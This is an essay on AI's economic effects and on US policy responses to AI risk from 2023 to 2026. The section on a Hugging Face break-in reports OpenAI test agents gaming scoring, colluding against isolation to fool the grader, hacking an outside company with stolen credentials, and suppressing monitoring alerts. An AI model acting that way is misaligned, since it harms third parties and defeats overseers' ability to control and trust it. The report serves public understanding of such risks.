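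The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly laboratories improve it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. John Diebold made much the same argument about automatic factories in 1952. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, calls people who take this view of AI's effect on jobs "the patient".

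Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to machine goals. They think a company would not put an AI that misreads instructions in charge of anything important, because the AI would already have failed at smaller jobs. Burck made a similar point in Fortune in 1964. This is a good reason to expect customers to reject clumsy products, but it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it has something to gain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer could reject them.

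Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, attribute slow effects to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to research a contract and four to check it. If AI makes the research instant, she can finish two contracts in an eight-hour day instead of one, however good the research is. If AI also takes over three of the four hours of checking, she can finish eight. The largest gain comes when AI takes over the last hour, because her time then no longer limits the number of contracts.

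Jones and Tonetti simulated the whole American economy in this way. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates rest on rough measurements. The two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in such bottlenecks.

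A weak link can also make an economy easier to damage. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system. The risk from AI could therefore be high even if growth is slow.

### Growth against extinction

Jones had already put the benefits and the danger into one calculation. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by g per cent a year but brings a yearly probability δ that everyone dies. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

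δ × v ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, running the AI for a year brings an expected loss of life equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption and a gain of 10 per cent, so society should start running it.

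When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, because v rises as people get richer and have more to lose. Economists call this the curvature of utility (their measure of wellbeing) and describe it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

In Jones's example, society should stop when v reaches 10. With γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is only 10 per cent, so society should never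 start with either value of γ.

Jones's second model has a single gamble at the beginning, and also allows AI to extend lives. It gives the largest risk of extinction that society should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
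| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The acceptable risk is only 7.1 per cent, even for unlimited consumption, because wellbeing has little room to rise. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's. It is 6 now and cannot exceed 7, however much consumption grows. Raising it from 6 to 7 is worth it only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or 14 per cent. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually deliver much of that gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

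Longer lives change how much risk is acceptable because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, and they don't lose value as people get richer. This part of the model is the most open to doubt. Jones counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would disagree, since only the first can end humanity. When he gives the future much more weight and assumes AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. Few people who care about future generations would want to take that risk for them.

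The calculation is useful because it shows that an enthusiast and a worrier may agree about the danger and differ only over what great wealth is worth. But the model can't show how likely a catastrophe is. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up", yet raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the model's result from 40 years of AI to none. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

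*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises another objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people and doesn't consider what incentives it would have. A machine might prefer trading with people to fighting them if they had something it wanted. But trade would offer little protection if the machine could take what it wanted more easily than buy it, and nobody could enforce a contract against it.

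### What risk reduction is worth

In his 2025 study, Jones assumed that AI would arrive anyway and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones also pointed to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output trying to avoid it.

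Spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. Jones calculated that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

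The 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value for a life. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 a person and, by his figures, cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. He seems to have compared ten years of benefits with one year of costs, and the simulations have the same problem.

The simpler argument still holds. Spending 1 per cent of a year's output, about $850 a person, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. In Jones's main case, the first 1 per cent achieves less than half that reduction. But his figure for how much spending reduces the risk is a guess, and the first safety measures in a neglected field are often the cheapest. The case for large spending therefore depends on evidence that particular measures work, and neither Jones nor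 anyone else has presented such evidence in these terms.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They found that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the probability of doom were about 1 per cent, which is at the low end of AI experts' estimates. They compared a risky AI with one that is certain to bring abundance, so the figure is the value of removing the danger completely, whether or not anyone knows how to do that.

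### What economists say in surveys

The most detailed survey of economists' forecasts ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues paid economists $100 an hour to answer questions that took about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, of whom 24 worked on AI, 43 worked on growth and technology, and two were especially well known. The researchers had invited thousands of experts, and those who accepted were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but could not adjust for the possibility that people with strong views were more willing to spend a day on the survey.

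The researchers described three scenarios for AI ability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. By late 2026, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the slow scenario already seemed to underestimate AI's ability at software work.

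The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. In the median forecast, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025 to 58.3 per cent in 2050, or to 55 per cent in the rapid scenario. Part of this fall comes from an ageing population. The researchers compared the rapid scenario with the slow one and attributed about 10 million lost jobs to AI.

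The economists were less certain than these medians suggest. Together they gave about a one in seven chance that, in the rapid scenario, fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving work. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If so, impressive new models will change fewer economists' minds than AI researchers might expect.

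Smaller polls also found little agreement on jobs. In 2025 the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading American economists, found that most expected AI to raise productivity but were unsure by how much. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three gains.

Economists have said much less about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues asked mainly about growth, work, wealth and policy. Economists mentioned existential risk in their written reasons, but as one of several things that might slow output growth. The 5 or 10 per cent risk that Jones cites came from AI researchers, who know more about the technology but have no special expertise in how companies, governments and markets would respond.

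In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It named large-scale job displacement as a possible risk but did not mention extinction or loss of control. Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek were among the organisers, and Acemoglu signed. The Decoder reported that Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke also signed.

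The statement gives a period of ten years but no quantity, and the words "may" and "could" allowed people with very different forecasts to sign. It is good evidence that prominent economists take the possibility seriously enough to want research and new institutions, but not that they expect mass unemployment. Some signers had a stake in the subject, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic.

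### Young workers and office jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who published their first results in August 2025 and updated them a year later. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But by June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

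The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of occupations, not a share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest, which put the first group about 19 per cent behind the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A young person who moves from a more exposed occupation to a less exposed one widens this gap twice, by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second. If each group began with 100 young people and 10 made that move, the gap would be 18 per cent with nobody out of work. Such moves may explain a good part of the result, since total employment of young people in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent. Young people still fared worse than older workers, because employment grew in every older age group.

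Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people. The ADP records can show this kind of loss, unlike the federal survey that Daniel Bell cited in 1965.

They are less good at revealing its cause. Several findings point towards AI. The falls occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them, and the gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and allowed for rising interest rates. Against this, the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

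Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested the cause more directly with Danish data. Karger and colleagues report that the pair found similar falls among young workers, but that these had little connection with whether a worker's company had adopted AI. This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. AI could still be a cause, because companies may hire less if they expect to use AI later, and growing companies may adopt it first, which could mask its effect on hiring.

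Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had hardly changed with exposure to AI. That is good evidence against a large effect on the whole workforce, but it could easily miss an effect confined to new graduates. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages in those sectors had not fallen. This could be because companies kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners, but it could also have nothing to do with AI.

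Even a job's "exposure" to AI is uncertain. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it. Some record what workers use AI for, and others estimate what AI could do. The five measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people most often describe as in danger.

Broader figures also show a loss of office jobs. In February 2026 the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* described falling employment since late 2022 in finance, information and business services, even as their output grew. It called this a sharp break from the steady growth of the 2010s, and attributed it to companies correcting excessive pandemic hiring and streamlining their operations, and to automation.

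A break in a trend doesn't show what caused it. The decline began around the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, before companies could have reorganised around it, so at least the early part probably had other causes. AI has since become much more capable and may explain more of the later losses.

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that any lasting effect of AI would probably take years to appear in the data, as the effects of earlier technologies did. Donald Michael said the same about computers in 1965. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by today's figures, but someone who relies on it can't also treat weak early signs as proof of a lasting effect.

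### Buggy whips and horses

People who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys still argue from history. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group in Washington, considers fears of job losses probably overblown, because innovation has not caused widespread unemployment in the past. Its example is the car, which hurt the makers of buggy whips but did not destroy the leather industry. The same example can support the opposite conclusion, because although leather workers could make other things, the car also replaced horses, which could not switch to other work. Wassily Leontief made the comparison with horses in his 1966 review of the Automation Commission's report.

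The tests that economists used in the 1960s are still useful. If machines were replacing workers across the economy, productivity should have surged, but by the end of 2025 it had not. Robert Solow found no sign in the 1950s that joblessness was becoming more concentrated among particular groups, whereas the ADP records show young people in occupations exposed to AI falling behind. The evidence of a structural problem is therefore somewhat stronger now than when the Triple Revolution committee wrote to President Johnson, though it concerns a much smaller group than the committee had in mind.

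Neither test can show what would happen if machines could do most mental work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that in earlier waves of innovation, "the generality of human capability" kept people employed and raised their wages. Farm workers moved to factories and factory workers' children moved to offices, because each new machine could do only a few of the things people could. A machine that can do most office work, and can learn new office jobs as quickly as companies invent them, would take over the kind of work most of those people moved into.

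That makes the 1960s a poor precedent for such a machine, but people still differ from horses because they also sell care, company, skilled handwork and their willingness to take responsibility. Comparative advantage would leave them some useful work, though perhaps not at a living wage. The weak-links argument is more encouraging for a while. A lawyer who checks contracts becomes more valuable each time AI takes over another part of the job, as long as customers want more contracts and few other people can do the checking. She loses that advantage suddenly when AI can do the checking too. Demand for horses similarly survived canals and railways, until the internal combustion engine replaced them.

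The speed of the change matters too. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. A 50-year-old accountant might retire before a slow change took her job, but in a fast one she would have to compete for other work with everyone else who had just lost an office job.

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed mostly expected people to find other work. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers and freelance programmers, yet the median economist still expected business and analytical jobs to remain about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, and care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 per cent. The scenario also includes robots that can help in any home or factory, so this forecast depends heavily on the robots being expensive or on customers being willing to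 pay more for a person.

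## What policymakers have made of AI risk arguments, 2023 to 2026

Wiener's warning about machine goals reached heads of government in 2023, more than sixty years after he published it in Science. The Trump administration turned away from it in 2025. In 2026 members of Congress from both parties took it up again, while the president called it a hoax.

### The attention of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also told senators that the government should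 license the most capable models.

Governments acted quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration whose list of dangers included one Wiener had warned about, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced models, and the EU added duties for the makers of the most powerful models to its AI Act, a general law it was already writing.

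The argument about AI risk was old, so it cannot explain why officials acted in 2023. By then, any minister could try ChatGPT at home. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became famous, and found that support for regulating AI had risen to a majority among Republicans. But warnings about AI appeared in the same months, so the survey can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's.

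Some critics thought officials were worrying about the wrong risks. In the summer of 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both.

### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement there, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press (2025). Britain did not sign either, and that week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In November the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The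 retreat therefore extended beyond the Trump administration, though the EU kept its requirements for the makers of powerful models.

According to Adamson and Madhani (2025), Vance's main stated objection was that "excessive regulation" could cripple a fast-growing industry. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He did not dismiss every concern, and Hodges (2025) quotes his assurance that they would not all "go out the window". His objections may be good reasons to avoid heavy regulation, but they are irrelevant to whether a machine will pursue the goal its makers want.

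Vance was more definite about jobs. The Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that AI would "never replace human beings" and that AI leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. The Automation Commission of 1966 had also been reassuring, but only after gathering evidence and only about the next ten years.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, came closest to arguing from evidence. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints. He argued that the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself so fast that it left the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar test scores, kept overtaking each other and were developing different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) includes his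 caveat that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change".

Sacks had reasonable evidence against one prediction, which derived from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. But it was too early for a full test, because no company yet had a machine that could do most AI research by itself. His evidence also has little bearing on machine goals, because five companies with equally capable models can all train models that cheat. Competition gives each company a reason to cut its testing short.

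His argument did not cause the change of policy, because Trump had revoked Biden's order more than six months earlier. Competition with China is a likelier cause. Sacks warned in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the race, according to Fortune (2026), and Republicans in Congress have often made the same point. The race with China is a reason to accept a risk, but it does not show that the risk is small, and the reason depends on China refusing to slow down. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

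Business interests pushed the same way. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". Later that year the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI laws. That money arrived after the policy had changed, but technology investors had already backed Trump in the 2024 election, and some, like Sacks, then joined his administration. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley an unlikely but durable marriage of convenience. It is hard to tell how much the investors persuaded Trump and how much he already agreed with them.

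Congress never fully shared the White House's view. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

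Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board over about five days. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed that others were running at the same time, and set up the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

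Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group.

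This was specification gaming on a far larger scale than in the chess and programming tests of 2025. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. Yet some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, which doesn't fit a simple picture of each agent maximising its own score. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this co-operation, so a programmer who carefully checked a single agent's goal could still have missed it.

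Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They did not examine how agents later got into OpenAI's own systems. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

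### Who changed their mind

Hawley opened a Senate investigation on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The investigation came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement and two weeks after the investigators' report. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in an interview that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me" (quoted in Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

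Two warnings that month also influenced them, alongside the break-in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits Coxon's resignation with sparking the new emphasis on reform. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". Hawley was already proposing AI laws before the break-in. The break-in probably added to the pressure, but nobody can say how many minds it changed by itself.

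President Trump did not change his mind. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a co-ordinated "psyop" tied to the elections. Neither claim addresses what the investigators had found in the transcripts. In Basu's account, Trump was enthusiastic about AI because it offered him a race with China, huge building projects, a booming stock market and a familiar enemy in experts who told him no.

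Two weeks later Trump nevertheless signed an agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The plan was voluntary, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* notes that calls for tighter rules were mounting. Trump had apparently not been persuaded that the danger was real, but he acted as though voters might believe it was.

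The next day Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how soon AI systems might communicate in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen a model reason partly in a form they did not fully understand. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an operator needs timely information as well as an off switch.

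The senators agreed much more on how serious the break-in was than on what to do about it. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, while most Republicans on the panel stayed closer to Trump's position. The hearing did not produce a consensus, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described as elusive two weeks earlier.

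### California goes to court

Courts can rule on an incident more easily than on a prediction. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argued that the company had misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and was therefore a "public nuisance" under state law. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He asked a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that it took the problem seriously and had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified.

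If every laboratory knew of the problem, that supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was unusually careless. No court has yet ruled on either point.

Existing law fits such cases badly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, and the law has no settled way to treat an agent's plan as anyone's intention. The case is hard to square with Arthur Samuel's 1960 argument that any intentions a machine seems to have come from its programmer. Ohm recommended strict liability, which Hawley put more simply as "if you break it, you pay for it". Under strict liability, a company pays for serious harm even if nobody intended it or was careless.

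Boone reports that Bonta's case also relies on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI will find it hard to dispute this evidence, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer, which would leave officials with fewer facts next time.

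The November elections strengthened the Democrats, and the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more investigations by Congress. New laws are less likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

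### Messengers with something to sell

It was hard to accuse Wiener of warning for profit, because he had turned down military funding and General Electric's business. The accusation is easier to make today because many of the best-known warnings come from people who sell AI.

A classic experiment suggests that speakers are less persuasive when they argue for their own interests and more persuasive when they argue against them. In 1966 Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students arguments about the powers of prosecutors and attributed them to a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, which would have suited him, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. By this logic, a company that calls its own product dangerous should be unusually convincing, since the warning could drive customers away.

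But listeners may disagree about what the company's interest is. Rogers took Amodei's warning as a confession. Sacks took it as a trick to win rules that would protect the dominant companies, and Vance had expressed a similar suspicion in Paris. Some people also think talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful and attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the faster development then caused the concern.

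Sacks says that companies that want everyone to slow down should slow themselves down, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has repeated this. It is a fair test of a company's sincerity but a poor test of whether the danger is real. If one of five equal competitors stops, the other four can take its customers and carry on, so it bears most of the cost and removes little of the risk. A company could therefore believe its own warning and still keep going, though it could also use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything.

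Much of the American public is suspicious too. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans lacked trust in AI executives, and only 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The poll doesn't show whether the warnings caused the distrust. People may distrust the executives because the executives keep building what they say is dangerous, or because they are rich and run technology companies.

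Employees who resign give up pay and influence, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at Hawley's hearing, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon's departure drew wide attention, but Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated". Even if he were right, that would be evidence about Coxon's motives, not about AI.

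Officials could rely less on these people if they had their own evaluator. The American testing institute set up in 2023 still exists, but its name and emphasis have changed. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The president calls the risk a hoax, and an evaluator that answers to him will find it hard to reassure anyone, even when its tests are sound.

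### What experiments and surveys show

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran the best test of whether catastrophic warnings crowd out concern about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

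This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint in Nature, that people can only worry about so much. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff, money and time for legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

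The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that talk of extinction is distracting American officials from AI's present harms. When California sued over the break-in, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice from its chatbot. At the hearing on rogue agents, Senator Ashley Moody asked about fraud and child safety. The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination and large-scale risks from powerful models. These cases show that governments can work on both kinds of risk, but they don't show how much more governments would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

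Schiff and Schiff (2023) sent emails about AI policy to 7,355 American state legislators and recorded whether they followed the links. Emails that told a story did about as well as emails with expert information, and both did better than a plain introduction to the organisation that sent them. This may help explain why a break-in or a resignation gets attention that a careful probability estimate does not. But following a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and the experiment did not test warnings of catastrophe.

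Public opinion hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so it does not explain why the White House turned against safety arguments in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, up from 38 per cent the year before, and the figure was still 50 per cent in 2025. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's claim that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's dislike of AI. Advocacy groups did spend a lot of money, but so did the industry, and people had their own reasons for disliking AI, including concern for their jobs.

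### Jobs, safety and the mandate of 1964

An October 2023 essay on the history site Bunk compares the debate over AI with the earlier one over automation, and suggests that the Automation Commission's bold proposals might suit the problems raised by AI. The US government has since produced several narrower plans.

In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left empty for the same reason. The count of empty posts is valuable because the government survey that Daniel Bell cited in 1965 missed everyone whom agencies never hired. But companies would have to decide for themselves which changes AI had caused, and a manager who cuts 100 jobs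 after a bad year could attribute the cuts to either AI or poor sales.

The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work and prepare for a range of scenarios. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wanted much more. In October 2025 his staff published a report saying AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They had asked ChatGPT how much of each occupation machines could take over. Like Luther Gulick's 1950 estimate, their figure measures the work machines could take over, not how many people would end up without jobs.

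Most of the safety proposals do not address jobs. Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, want companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Gallego has proposed a Senate committee on AI with the power to demand documents and witnesses. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and imprison violators for up to 20 years. The testing bill by Hawley and Blumenthal is an exception because it covers serious damage to "healthy labor markets" as well as loss of control, so one programme would examine both of Wiener's warnings.

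| | Who does the work | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Commission (1964) | Fourteen people from outside the government | The next ten years | Machine goals; machines that can do most work |
| Job Impacts Clarity bill (2025) | Companies and agencies, reporting to the Department of Labor | Each past quarter | Forecasts; machine goals |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Current and coming models | What to do for people who lose their jobs |
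| Thune and Klobuchar's plan (2026) | AI companies | Current and coming models | Jobs |

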